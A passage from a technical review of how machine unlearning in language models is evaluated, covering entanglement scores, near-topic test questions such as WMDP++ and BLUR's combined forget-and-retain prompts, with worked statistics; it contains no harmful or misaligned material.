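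Thaker and colleagues do not dismiss filters. When users can reach a model only through a company's servers, a filter may be a reasonable way to withhold information and may work better than changing the weights. But it offers no protection once someone has a copy of the model. It also has to recognise every relevant request, and real requests seldom contain the full name of everyone they concern.

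Methods that change the weights have no separate classifier, but they could take a similar shortcut. For example, refusal training might teach a model to recognise the style of the forget questions and decline anything that looks like them. If a simple rule separates the two sets, a method could have used this shortcut, but it may not have. Some separation is unavoidable, since a good enough classifier can learn any boundary that a person can draw. The warning sign is a rule that ignores meaning, such as a list of names or a word in a header. An evaluator can test for this by searching for names and keywords, training a small classifier on half of the questions, and repeating the test with headers and formatting removed.

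TOFU fails this check even though its forget and retain sets are so similar. How easily examples can be sorted into the two sets is therefore a poor guide to how similar the sets are, and similarity needs to be measured separately.

### Distance inside the model

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed an entanglement score that compares the two sets as the original model represents them. The model turns each example into a list of numbers, its embedding, which Zhao and colleagues read off just before the final layer. An embedding can be treated as a point in space. If *F* is the forget set, *R* the retain set, φ an example's embedding, μ<sub>F</sub> and μ<sub>R</sub> the average points of the two sets, and μ the average of all the data, the score is

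$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_F-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own centre, and the denominator measures the distance between the two centres. A high score means the sets are spread out compared with the gap between them, so they overlap.

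If the forget set is (0, 0) and (0, 2) and the retain set is (6, 0) and (6, 2), their centres are (0, 1) and (6, 1), and the average of all four points is (3, 1). Every point is at distance 1 from the centre of its own set, so the numerator is 1 + 1 = 2. Each centre is at distance 3 from the overall average, so the denominator is ½(9 + 9) = 9, and the score is 2/9, or about 0.22. If the retain points move to (2, 0) and (2, 2), the spread within each set stays the same, but each centre is only 1 away from the new overall average, so the denominator falls to 1 and the score rises to 2.

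Zhao and colleagues used image classifiers to test whether entanglement makes unlearning harder. They sorted the training images by distance from the overall centre, then made each forget set from 3,000 consecutive images in a different part of the list. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the low, medium and high entanglement sets had average entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

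They judged each unlearned model by its accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. For each of the three they took the absolute gap Δ between the unlearned model and a retrained one, and combined the gaps into a single measure:

$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_F)(1-\Delta_R)(1-\Delta_{\text{test}})$$

ToW stands for "tug of war", and a perfect score is 1. A model whose accuracy differs from the retrained model's by 10 points on the forget set and by 5 points on each of the other two sets scores 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81.

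Every method did worse on highly entangled sets than on less entangled ones, and methods that give the forget images wrong labels declined most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forcing one image into the wrong class also moves its close neighbours into that class, including those in the retain set. In Dolgova and Stich's experiments with couches, however, random labels harmed the remaining couches less than gradient ascent did, so neither study alone is a sound basis for ranking methods.

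The forget sets may also have differed in ways other than entanglement. Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning is usually harder when the model has memorised the forget images. A model has memorised an image if it gets the image right only because it was in the training data. They left the relation between memorisation and entanglement to later work.

The score is less well tested for language models. To compute it, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over each text and scaled the result to length 1. They checked the score against two other distance measures.

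An evaluator can copy this procedure, but the absolute score means little on its own. The medium-entanglement group on CIFAR-100 scored about 2,831, higher than the high-entanglement group on CIFAR-10. The relative size of the sets also affects the score. With the same spreads and the same gap between centres, a forget set that is tiny next to the retain set scores half as much as one the same size as the retain set. Scores are best compared within one model, for forget sets of similar size.

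The score can also fail to reflect a few near items in a large retain set. In the two-dimensional example, if the forget points stay the same but the retain set becomes nine points at (10, 1) and one at (0, 1), in the middle of the forget set, the score is only 0.34. That is close to the score for the well-separated sets, even though the worst damage is likely at the one near point. It helps to compute the score separately for each subject of an exam, or to list the retain questions nearest to the forget set.

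### Predicting damage before unlearning

If damage depends on distance, some of the damage should be predictable. *PreUnlearn*, from June 2026, tested this on passages from Wikipedia. A small language model turned each passage into an embedding, and a clustering program grouped the passages into ten topics. The study drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each from these topics. It then unlearned every set from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions.

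It measured perplexity on three groups of text: the forget set itself, other passages on the same topic, and passages on the other nine topics. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. When Llama unlearned with gradient ascent, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget sets, 3.8 times on the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. The order was the same for both models and all three methods. But with NPO and UNDIAL, perplexity on the forget sets rose to at most 1.65 times its original value, so there was much less forgetting that could spread to other passages.

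To compare runs of different strength, the study divides the damage on an evaluation set *e* by the damage on the forget set *f*. If unlearning multiplies perplexity on the two sets by *k<sub>e</sub>* and *k<sub>f</sub>*, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\log k_e}{\log k_f}$$

A value of 0 means that unlearning did not damage the other passages, and 1 means that it damaged them as much as the forget set. The averages for Llama with gradient ascent correspond to roughly 0.8 for passages on the same topic and 0.5 for passages on other topics. Gradient ascent used no retain data here, which helps explain why the damage spread to other topics.

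The study then trained statistical models to predict ρ from 80 features of the texts, such as their length, variety of vocabulary and position in the embedding space, without using gradients or the unlearned models. The distance between the centres of the two sets was by far the strongest single predictor, and damage was lower when they were farther apart. Damage was higher when the forget passages were long and similar to one another. Features that compare the two sets were more useful than features of the evaluation set alone, so identifying vulnerable knowledge requires knowing what the model is meant to forget.

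On a tenth topic not used in training, the best predictor for each model and method explained 58% to 89% of the variation in ρ. This is encouraging, but it is only one topic, and the best predictor was chosen after the results were known. The paper's rank correlations between predicted and actual damage, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation, are also hard to reconcile. For UNDIAL, one passage gives 0.86 to 0.90 across both models, while a table gives 0.59 for Llama on what appears to be the same test.

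In that table, the distance between centres alone predicts the damage as well as all 80 features do for UNDIAL (0.60 against 0.59), but less well for gradient ascent (0.43 against 0.54) and NPO (0.35 against 0.56). A single distance therefore gives a first estimate with little compute, but it misses part of what drives the damage.

The larger doubt is whether perplexity measures lost knowledge, since a model can become worse at predicting the wording of a passage and still know the facts in it. *PreUnlearn* checks this once, with a multiple-choice quiz on the passages given to Llama after unlearning with gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget sets, 3.6 on passages about the same topic and 2.9 on passages about other topics. Perplexity gives the same order, but the gap between same-topic and other-topic passages is only 0.7 points, far smaller than the perplexity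 figures would suggest. Either perplexity exaggerates how quickly the loss of facts fades with distance, or the quiz was not sensitive enough to show the difference.

For now, a forecast of this kind is most useful for choosing which retain topics to test most. An evaluator can rank candidate topics by their distance from the forget set and write the most questions for the closest ones. The evaluator still has to ask the model those questions after unlearning, because the forecast gives little indication of how many correct answers the model will lose.

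### The case for disjoint sets

One advantage of disjoint sets is that evaluators know the model should fail the forget questions and pass the retain questions. Thaker and colleagues, who criticise the design, note that if a retain question depends on the forget data, successful unlearning should lower the retain score, so an evaluator cannot tell whether a drop is good or bad.

Disjoint sets also rule out leakage, in which training on the retain data teaches the model facts it is supposed to lose. If the sets overlap, a correct answer to a forget question may mean that unlearning failed, or that it worked and the model then relearned the fact from the retain data.

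*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) made low similarity part of its quality control. Its benchmark, SciUnlearn, tests whether a model can unlearn claims from research papers, including papers that journals have since retracted. Some retain questions cover background in the same paper, and others cover claims from the most similar paper it cites.

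To check for overlap, Paul and colleagues compared the questions on each forget paper with the retain questions and recorded the highest cosine similarity, where 1 means identical embeddings. The average was about 0.53, and no paper reached 0.8, their threshold for significant overlap. They conclude that the sets are effectively disjoint in meaning and that this validates the dataset's construction.

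SciUnlearn's similarity control makes it unlikely that a forget question has a near copy among the retain questions for some other paper. But the comparison leaves out the retain material matched to each forget paper, where the closest pairs should be. A similarity below 0.8 also doesn't prove that two questions depend on different facts. Most importantly, low similarity cannot establish that closely related knowledge survives unlearning. SciUnlearn's matched questions are better suited to testing that than the comparison used to validate the benchmark.

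Disjoint sets were useful in another part of Paul and colleagues' design. They wrote two forget sets with different questions about the same claims and unlearned only one of them. On the medical papers, gradient difference cut OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's share of exactly correct answers from 79% to 36% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 66% to 61% on the others. Because the two sets had no questions in common, this gap shows that the model had mostly unlearned the questions rather than the claims.

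Their results also show why close retain questions should not replace a broad exam. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearned the same medical questions through NPO with retain training, exact answers to background questions from the same papers rose from 83% to 94%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 65% to 47%. The rise suggests that the training included those background questions or very similar ones. Testing only on the close questions would have missed the damage, so an evaluation needs both close questions and a broad exam, and the close questions must be ones the method has never trained on.

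## Testing harmless questions close to the removed topic

A test of near knowledge compares the model's answers before and after unlearning on harmless questions that are as close as possible to the forget questions. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) built such a test in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* as part of WMDP++, an extension of WMDP. Their procedure is simple enough to copy for another topic.

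### Writing the questions

Diamant and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.2 WMDP's hazardous questions on biology and computer security and asked it for 25 categories in each domain. This ties the new questions to the knowledge the benchmark targets for removal. A list of topics from a textbook would probably include a lot of biology far from that target.

GPT-5.2 then wrote four multiple-choice questions for each category, 100 per domain. It handled five categories at a time, using the original questions as a guide to format, style and depth. The biology instructions were to ask about mechanisms, molecular structure, evolutionary history and the principles of diagnosis, and to avoid recipes for producing or enhancing pathogens. The computer security instructions allowed questions about how a vulnerability works or how defenders detect an attack, but prohibited working attack code and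 the naming of specific targets.

Three language models, one of them GPT-5.2 itself, checked whether the marked answer was correct, whether the question needed professional knowledge, and whether it could help someone do harm. A human expert also reviewed the security questions and found them relevant, correct and safe. No expert reviewed the biology questions, because this would have taken too much of a specialist's time. Diamant and colleagues argue that the results of the security review show that the procedure works. That is reasonable for the correctness of the answers but less so for safety, because it takes a specialist to judge which virology questions are harmless. If some questions ask for knowledge that a developer would want removed, the test counts intended forgetting as damage.

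The last step is to test the original models on the questions. Llama-3-8B answered all 100 biology questions and 97 of the security questions correctly, and Zephyr-7B answered 98 and 96. Scores this high could mean that someone kept only the questions the models got right. That would exaggerate the damage from unlearning, because the set would include lucky guesses, and almost any change to the model would lower the score. The paper's appendix describes the procedure in detail and mentions no such selection.

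The scores suggest the questions are easier than intended. The instructions called for PhD-level questions, but Zephyr scored 98% on the biology set and only 72% on high-school and college biology from MMLU. This may be because the correct options stand out, for instance by being longer or more carefully worded. An evaluator can check this by showing a model the four options without the question. If it still scores well above 25%, the options contain clues.

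*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) gives general conditions for harmless questions close to the removed topic. No question may require information that the developer wants removed, and people must judge whether it does. The original model must also score well above chance, because otherwise the score has little room to fall after unlearning.

They recommend checking closeness in two ways. One compares the texts' embeddings, and the other counts how many of the weights that matter most for each text are shared. The two checks can disagree. Among the benchmarks they tested, MUSE's book texts were the closest in meaning to their forget data. In Zephyr, however, the forget data shared fewer of its most important weights with these texts than with ordinary Wikipedia articles. If a model still knows such texts after unlearning, that is weaker evidence that the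 method is selective than their similarity in meaning suggests.

### Damage that a broad exam missed

The clearest result in WMDP++ comes from RMU on Zephyr-7B. Diamant and colleagues tested the unlearned model that RMU's developers had published, so the result doesn't depend on settings Diamant's team chose. The table gives percentage accuracy on the biology questions and on MMLU. The last column shows how much of the accuracy above 25%, the level expected from guessing, remained after unlearning.

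| Questions | Before | After | Above-chance accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (forget) | 65.9 | 31.7 | 16 |
| Near biology | 98.0 | 47.0 | 30 |
| High-school and college biology | 72.0 | 69.2 | 94 |
| All of MMLU | 58.7 | 57.6 | 97 |

An evaluator who used only MMLU would report a loss of about one point. On MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, the loss was about three points, probably that small because most of a biology course has little to do with pathogens. On the near questions, accuracy fell by 51 points. RMU removed 70% of the model's above-chance accuracy on these questions and 84% on the hazardous ones, so it damaged both to a similar degree.

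Accuracy on the security questions fell by almost the same amount, from 96% to 46%, while accuracy on MMLU's computing questions fell only from 56.5% to 52.0%. An expert had reviewed the security questions, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain the drop. Wrong answer keys are unlikely in biology too, because a model that knew the subject would have scored poorly against them before unlearning.

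In other cases the ordinary retain set was enough to reveal the damage. After RMU unlearning of biology, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 60% to 40% on MMLU and from 75% to 38% on high-school and college biology. The near score dropped from 100% to 26%, but the MMLU drop was already enough to reject the model. Near questions add most when scores on the broad exam hold up. Diamant and colleagues had chosen the settings for this run themselves, looking for a large drop on WMDP with little loss on MMLU, but they evidently did not find a good compromise.

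### How precise 100 questions can be

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The model's 47% on 100 questions after RMU has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it might answer 37% to 57% of all similar questions. The Wilson interval, which works better near 100% than the formula behind that margin, puts the original model's 98% between about 93% and 99%. These ranges are at least 36 points apart, so 100 questions are plenty to establish that RMU did serious damage.

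A test of about 100 questions is too small for finer comparisons. When two methods both score around 50%, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 14 points. Comparing their answers question by question can narrow that margin, since both were tested on the same questions. Four questions per category give almost no information about any one category. An evaluator would need about 385 questions to get the margin on a single score down to 5 points, and about 1,070 to get it down to 3.

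The formula also assumes that each question is an independent draw. Questions in the same category may test closely related facts, so the model may get all of them right or all of them wrong. In that case, 100 questions provide less information than the formula implies. The margin of error does not cover faults in the questions themselves, such as clues in the answer options.

Small samples have given misleading results. Ataee and Triantafillou tested unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on college biology and virology questions from MMLU. All the scores in their main comparison are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that it used about 40 questions. In that comparison, RMU scored 60%, while ATU, a method that hardly changed the model, scored 75%. On all 310 questions in these subjects, which they also report, RMU scored 60.6% and ATU 64.2%, so RMU's apparent loss relative to ATU shrinks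 from 15 points to less than 4. In computer security, the loss was similar at both sizes, at 25 points in the small sample and 24 on the full 100 questions.

### Grading written answers

A multiple-choice score records only whether the model picks the right option. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, instead asked open-ended questions and had GPT-4o mini grade the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually means the answer was incomplete or unintelligible.

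Ko and colleagues built the near prompts from keywords in the forget data. For three methods, this data was 50 harmful questions and answers on subjects such as drugs and weapons, and four keywords from each pair gave 200 prompts. For RMU, five keywords from each of 200 biomedical texts gave 1,000 prompts. GPT-4o mini then discarded prompts that made no sense and any that the forget data might help to answer. This left 161 prompts for the first three methods but only 105 for RMU. They think RMU lost so many because biomedical papers contain a lot of ordinary biology. The filter keeps intended forgetting out of the score, but it may also remove the questions closest to the removed topic.

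| Method | Mean score on near prompts | Near prompts with the lowest score, after | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| NPO with retain training | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |

LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers and on retain data. Before unlearning, none of the near prompts received the lowest score. After unlearning, 75.2% did under the worst of the four methods, which is the figure the paper's introduction quotes. The other methods ranged from 32% to 46%, still far more damage than the MMLU scores suggest.

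Part of this contrast comes from the format. A model can lose the ability to write a sensible paragraph and still pick the right option on MMLU. MT-Bench is a fairer comparison because it is also a general test but grades written answers. Scores fell from 6.7 to 5.5 under gradient ascent with a KL penalty and from 7.3 to 7.0 under RMU. These drops are larger in relative terms than those on MMLU but much smaller than those on the near prompts, so distance from the removed topic matters as well as format.

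The scores also don't separate lost facts from broken language. In a separate grading by criterion, RMU's answers to the near questions fell from 4.9 to 3.0 out of 5 for accuracy and from 4.8 to 2.9 for fluency.

To test how robust the results were, Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU three times, adjusting all the model's weights instead of training a small add-on. Three judge models agreed closely, each giving the lowest score to between 21% and 24% of the near answers. Results varied much more between runs. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the mean score after unlearning was about 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. A single unlearning run is therefore weak evidence about a method, even with a reliable judge.

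The abstract cites a higher figure, 98.7%, which is the share of answers that received the lowest score on a different group of prompts. Ko and colleagues trained a second language model to write these prompts, rewarding it for valid questions that the unlearned model answered badly. They kept only the prompts with the highest reward, which required an unintelligible answer. For RMU, this produced 1,627 prompts. They removed those that overlapped with the forget data and then filtered the rest for variety, which left 75. When the unlearned model answered those 75 again, 74 answers received the lowest score.

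If questions are chosen because the model failed them, the failure rate on that set will be close to 100%. This result shows that such questions exist and that an automated search can find them, but not how often an ordinary user would run into one.

The subjects of these prompts are more informative than the percentage. For RMU, the search mostly found questions about viruses, vaccines and diagnosis, including one on how virology relates to other sciences. For the other three methods, it also found failures on everyday subjects, such as how to recognise an edible mushroom or catch a butterfly. Such a search can reveal damage outside the neighbourhood chosen for a near test. To estimate how common the damage is, the evaluator must write new questions on the subjects found, without looking at the model's answers while writing them.

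### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Near scores alone can make a weak method look selective. The table lists the methods Diamant and colleagues tested on Zephyr-7B in biology, ordered by how much each one forgot, with accuracy in percent. SimNPO is a version of NPO without the comparison to the original model. ELM trains the model to write about the forget topic as a novice would. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forget step that points along the retain gradients.

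| Method | WMDP biology | Near biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9 | 98 | 58.7 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 26 | 42.3 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 28 | 52.8 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 36 | 52.7 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 47 | 57.6 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 67 | 47.4 |

SimNPO has the best near score, but it also kept half of the original above-chance accuracy on the hazardous questions. Near scores and WMDP scores rank the methods in the same order. The two rankings also match for the security questions on Zephyr, and on Llama-3-8B they differ in each domain by one swap of neighbouring methods. The ranking by near score may therefore mainly reflect how much knowledge each method removed overall.

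Methods can be compared fairly only if they have forgotten equally much, and the paper contains one such pair. On Llama-3-8B, SimNPO and OrthoGrad both reduced accuracy on the WMDP security questions to 27.6%. SimNPO then scored 35% on the near questions and OrthoGrad 57%, a difference well outside the margin of error. Both scored 29% on MMLU's computing questions, so those questions did not show the difference, even though they are the part of MMLU closest to the removed topic.

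Even this pair leaves some doubt, because both methods had almost reached chance on the forget questions. Accuracy can't fall much below 25%, so one method may have kept changing the model long after its forget score stopped falling. It is better to compare methods at a forget score above that floor, such as 35%. An evaluator can save copies of the model at intervals during unlearning, test each copy on both sets of questions, and record the near score at the point where the forget score reaches 35%.

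Ko and colleagues tested LLMU at three points in one run, and the results show how much the stopping point matters. The middle column gives the share of answers to the forget questions that a language model classified as harmful.

| Training step | Harmful answers | Near prompts with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 0.0% |
| 600 | 4% | 0.6% |
| 740 | 0% | 38.5% |

Almost all of the near damage came after step 600, when the model would have given only about two harmful answers on the 50 examples in the forget set. Ko and colleagues trained each method except RMU until no harmful answers remained, and the near scores in their main results depend heavily on that rule. A developer who stopped at step 600 would have reported nearly the same forgetting with hardly any near damage. The general MT-Bench score also fell from 6.3 to 5.1 after step 600, so by the end the model was getting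 worse well beyond the near topics.

### Separating near damage from general collapse

A low score on nearby questions can mean that unlearning spread to neighbouring knowledge, or that the whole model stopped working. Ataee and Triantafillou tell these apart by dividing the questions into forget, adjacent and generic groups. For WMDP, the adjacent questions come from the MMLU subjects closest to the target, which are virology, college biology and computer security. The generic questions come from the rest of MMLU. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The adjacent scores come from the small samples described earlier, so only large differences are meaningful.

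| Method | Forget, biology | Adjacent, biology | Forget, security | Adjacent, security | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8 | 77.5 | 44.2 | 75.0 | 65.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 60.0 | 25.9 | 50.0 | 64.7 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 | 47.5 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 61.4 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 72.5 | 27.6 | 55.0 | 62.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 25.0 | 26.6 | 40.0 | 26.8 |

The forget and adjacent questions alone suggest that gradient ascent and adaptive RMU both badly damage knowledge close to the removed topic. Adding the generic questions shows that gradient ascent ruined the whole model, while adaptive RMU did most of its harm near that topic. If the test had used only forget and generic questions, adaptive RMU would have looked like a success.

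Ataee and Triantafillou summarise selectivity as the relative drop in accuracy on the forget questions minus the relative drop on the adjacent ones. For RMU, these drops are 48.4% and 27.9%, a gap of 20.5 points. The measure is flawed because it doesn't correct for guessing. The original model averages 57% on the forget questions and 76% on the adjacent ones. If both fell to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, the relative drops would be 56% and 67%, and the gap would be −11 points instead of zero. Counting only accuracy above chance avoids this. By that count, RMU removed 86% of the model's knowledge on the forget questions and 41% on the adjacent ones.

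A single score for the adjacent group can also hide differences between its subjects. On the full set of questions, adaptive RMU scored 71% in college biology, close to the 77% of the nearly unchanged ATU model, but in virology it scored 31% to ATU's 53%. Each adjacent subject therefore needs its own score, and the closest subjects need the most questions.

One might hope to skip the questions and look for damage inside the model. Ataee and Triantafillou tried this with a measure of how strongly the loss on a text depends on each weight *w<sub>i</sub>*:

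$$F_i=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

Here *C* is a collection of texts and *L(x)* is the model's loss on text *x*. They compared these values before and after unlearning, separately for forget texts and adjacent texts. Under DPO, a form of preference training, the values changed by 17.8% on the adjacent texts but only 7.6% on the forget texts. Yet accuracy on the adjacent questions fell by only 6.6% in relative terms.

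Across 12 methods, the gap between forget and adjacent texts inside the model had almost no correlation with the gap in accuracy (−0.13). The internal changes may not have affected answers, or there may have been too few adjacent questions to detect the damage. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend the internal measure for choosing which models to test further, not as a substitute for questions.

### Questions that share only a word

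A harmless question can resemble a forget question in meaning, vocabulary or form. Ko and colleagues mention that a forget text on mixing dangerous chemicals could lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking, so some of their prompts were probably close only in vocabulary. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested the three kinds of closeness separately.

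One of their forget topics was the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They arranged one group of questions in 16 levels by closeness in meaning, from other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, to distant topics. Another group shared only a word with the target, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep in the Pacific. A third group copied the form of a forget question, for instance by asking how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

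In one experiment, they made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the Challenger disaster using retain data on other space topics, so that the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget data. They then asked ten harmless questions containing the word, including which carmaker produces the Challenger and which ship gave Challenger Deep its name. After RMU, the model answered all ten with gibberish. When they wrote "challenger" in lowercase, the same model gave readable answers, though many were wrong.

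JensUn, which trains the model to reply "No idea" to forget questions, inserted some form of "No" into six of the ten answers, and into two when the word was not capitalized. NPO mentioned the shuttle disaster in two answers. Two of the six methods stayed fluent throughout. The original model also got some of these questions wrong, so an evaluator has to compare each answer with both the original model's answer and the correct one.

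Ten questions about one word in a small model can't show how common the problem is. But if the answer to a question about cars depends on a capital letter, the model can't simply have lost its knowledge of cars. RMU had apparently trained it to react to the word, much as a crude filter would.

The same reaction could explain what looks like damage to knowledge close to the removed topic. RMU lowered accuracy on other facts about the shuttle from 44% to 0%. On the next five levels, accuracy was 36.0% before and 37.6% after, and on general knowledge it fell only from 86% to 84%. The loss seems to stop sharply at the edge of the topic. Questions about the shuttle nearly always have to name it, so the model may still contain these facts and fail only because the name appears.

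WMDP++ results are similarly ambiguous because GPT-5.2 wrote the near questions to imitate the style and terminology of the hazardous ones. The drop from 98% to 47% may reflect both lost knowledge and a reaction to familiar terms. Either way, someone who asks the model a harmless virology question gets a bad answer, so the test does detect real harm. An evaluator can help separate the two causes by rewriting the near questions in plain language and adding questions that share only vocabulary or only form with the forget questions.

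RWKU supplies about 57 near questions for each famous person, so an evaluator does not have to write them. But the questions come from Wikipedia links, which may lead to the person's best-known work or just to the city where the person was born. Peleg and colleagues criticise RWKU for not controlling how close its retain questions are to the target. An evaluator can sort the questions by similarity to the forget questions and report results for the closest ones separately. Reading a sample of the answers is also useful, because ROUGE-L can give a low score to a correct answer that uses different words.

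The prompt also affects the near score. Diamant and colleagues repeated their biology test with solved near questions before each new one. Zephyr's accuracy after ELM rose from 28% to 93%, so most of the knowledge was still there even though accuracy was low without the examples. After RMU, adding the examples lowered accuracy from 47% to 25%, while the original model scored 99% with them. RMU therefore appears to preserve near knowledge much better than ELM when tested without examples, but worse when tested with them.

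## Testing forget and retain questions in one prompt

The tests so far give the model one question at a time. But a user may ask about a removed topic and a harmless one together, or mention the removed topic while asking about something else. A model retrained without the forget set would lack knowledge of the removed topic and answer the rest as usual. Many unlearned models instead refuse the whole prompt or answer all of it, and a benchmark that tests forget and retain questions separately cannot detect this.

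### Two authors in one prompt

Thaker and colleagues combined TOFU questions by putting one about a forget author and one about a retain author in the same prompt. One prompt asks for the notable author born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 7 February 1952, then for the full name of the author born in Accra, Ghana, on 17 July 1953. The answers are Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should forget, and Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should keep.

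A retrained model gives no name for the author from Astana and makes up a detail about his work, but it names Ampomah correctly. The refusal-trained model replies to the whole prompt with "I'm not sure I can help with that", so the user doesn't get Ampomah's name either. ECO's classifier labels the prompt a retain question, so the user gets both names.

To measure how often this happens, Thaker and colleagues used the version of TOFU that removes 20 authors. They asked each retain question alone, then again in the same prompt after a forget question. They used ROUGE-L to compare the model's answer to the retain question with the correct answer, scoring the whole reply if it had no separate second answer. Refusal training and ECO both scored high on retain questions alone and much lower on combined questions, mostly because they treated the whole prompt as a forget question. ECO's leak of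 Abilov's name was therefore not its usual error. Gradient ascent scored about the same in both conditions, but it did worse than the other two on retain questions alone.

### BLUR's combined questions

Hu and colleagues extended the idea to four datasets in BLUR.

| Dataset | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 questions on 20 invented authors | Questions on the other invented authors |
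| Who's Harry Potter | 200 new questions written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,000 questions on ten other fiction series |
| WMDP | Biology and chemistry questions, rewritten without answer options | 713 questions on seven college subjects |
| RWKU | 1,702 questions on famous people, at most ten per person | Questions on unrelated subjects, such as car brands and sports clubs |

One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and then asks for the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. Another asks a laboratory question about norovirus and then a question about Euler's theorem in number theory. In the printed examples, the forget question always comes first.

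Hu and colleagues recorded the original model's answer to each retain question asked alone. BLUR uses that answer as the reference, whether or not it is correct, and the retain score is the ROUGE-L recall of the unlearned model's reply against it. The table gives this score first for retain questions alone, then for combined questions. SCRUB trains a model so that its outputs differ from the original model's on forget data and match them on retain data.

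| Method | Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.311 → 0.142 | 0.234 → 0.056 | 0.249 → 0.092 | 0.323 → 0.308 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 0.303 → 0.147 | 0.287 → 0.080 | 0.258 → 0.094 | 0.586 → 0.384 |
| NPO | 0.302 → 0.151 | 0.188 → 0.057 | 0.191 → 0.053 | 0.523 → 0.299 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 0.296 → 0.140 | 0.196 → 0.032 | 0.212 → 0.058 | 0.572 → 0.359 |
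| SCRUB | 0.256 → 0.104 | 0.334 → 0.104 | 0.333 → 0.109 | 0.484 → 0.277 |

On benchmarks other than TOFU, every method lost at least half of its retain score when the prompt also included a forget question. Hu and colleagues conclude that popular unlearning methods retain knowledge poorly when a prompt contains both forget and retain questions.

### The missing score for the original model

The table has no row for the original model because BLUR doesn't report that model's score on the combined questions. The appendix adds the TOFU results but gives only perplexity for the original model. Some of the drop could therefore come from asking two questions at once, which might also lower the original model's score.

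One of BLUR's own examples suggests that even the original model would get a low retain score when a prompt combines forget and retain questions. Asked only about Euler's theorem, the original Zephyr model starts its answer with a prime number and an integer relatively prime to it. Asked about norovirus and then Euler's theorem, it starts with an integer that is the product of distinct prime factors. The second answer shares little wording with the first, so it would score low.

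The problem may be worse for the Harry Potter questions, where the original model is Llama-2-7B without chat training. It continues text and hasn't been trained to respond to each request in a list. Its perplexity was nearly the same for retain questions alone (1.53) and combined questions (1.54), so the longer prompts did not make its text incoherent, but a fluent reply can still ignore the second question.

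Perplexity also shows that some of the unlearned models answered poorly even when given retain questions alone. On WMDP, the gradient ascent model's answers to these questions had a perplexity of 108, compared with 1.4 for the original model. On combined questions, its perplexity was 574. The model was therefore already writing something close to gibberish before the fall from 0.234 to 0.056.

### Why gradient ascent looks stable in one study and weak in the other

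Gradient ascent was the most stable of the three methods that Thaker and colleagues tested, but it lost more than half of its score on three datasets in BLUR. The two teams scored replies differently. Thaker and colleagues compared the answers with the correct ones and, where possible, scored only the part of the reply that addressed the retain question. In BLUR, Hu and colleagues compared the whole reply with the original model's wording, so a correct answer in different words counts as a loss.

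On TOFU, however, the two studies agree. Gradient ascent's score fell only from 0.323 to 0.308 in BLUR. The choice of reference answer matters little on TOFU because the original model was fine-tuned on the correct answers and repeats them almost word for word. On the other three datasets, it writes new answers whose wording can change with the prompt. The studies therefore differ because of the datasets as well as the measures.

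The stability on TOFU also does not mean that gradient ascent preserved much. A score of 0.323 is lower than the 0.36 that Llama-2-7B achieved before it had seen any of the invented authors, so the model had little knowledge of them left to lose. Adding a KL penalty led to a much larger drop, from 0.586 to 0.384, but the final score was still higher. Evaluators should therefore look at the combined score as well as the size of the drop.

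### The SEPS score

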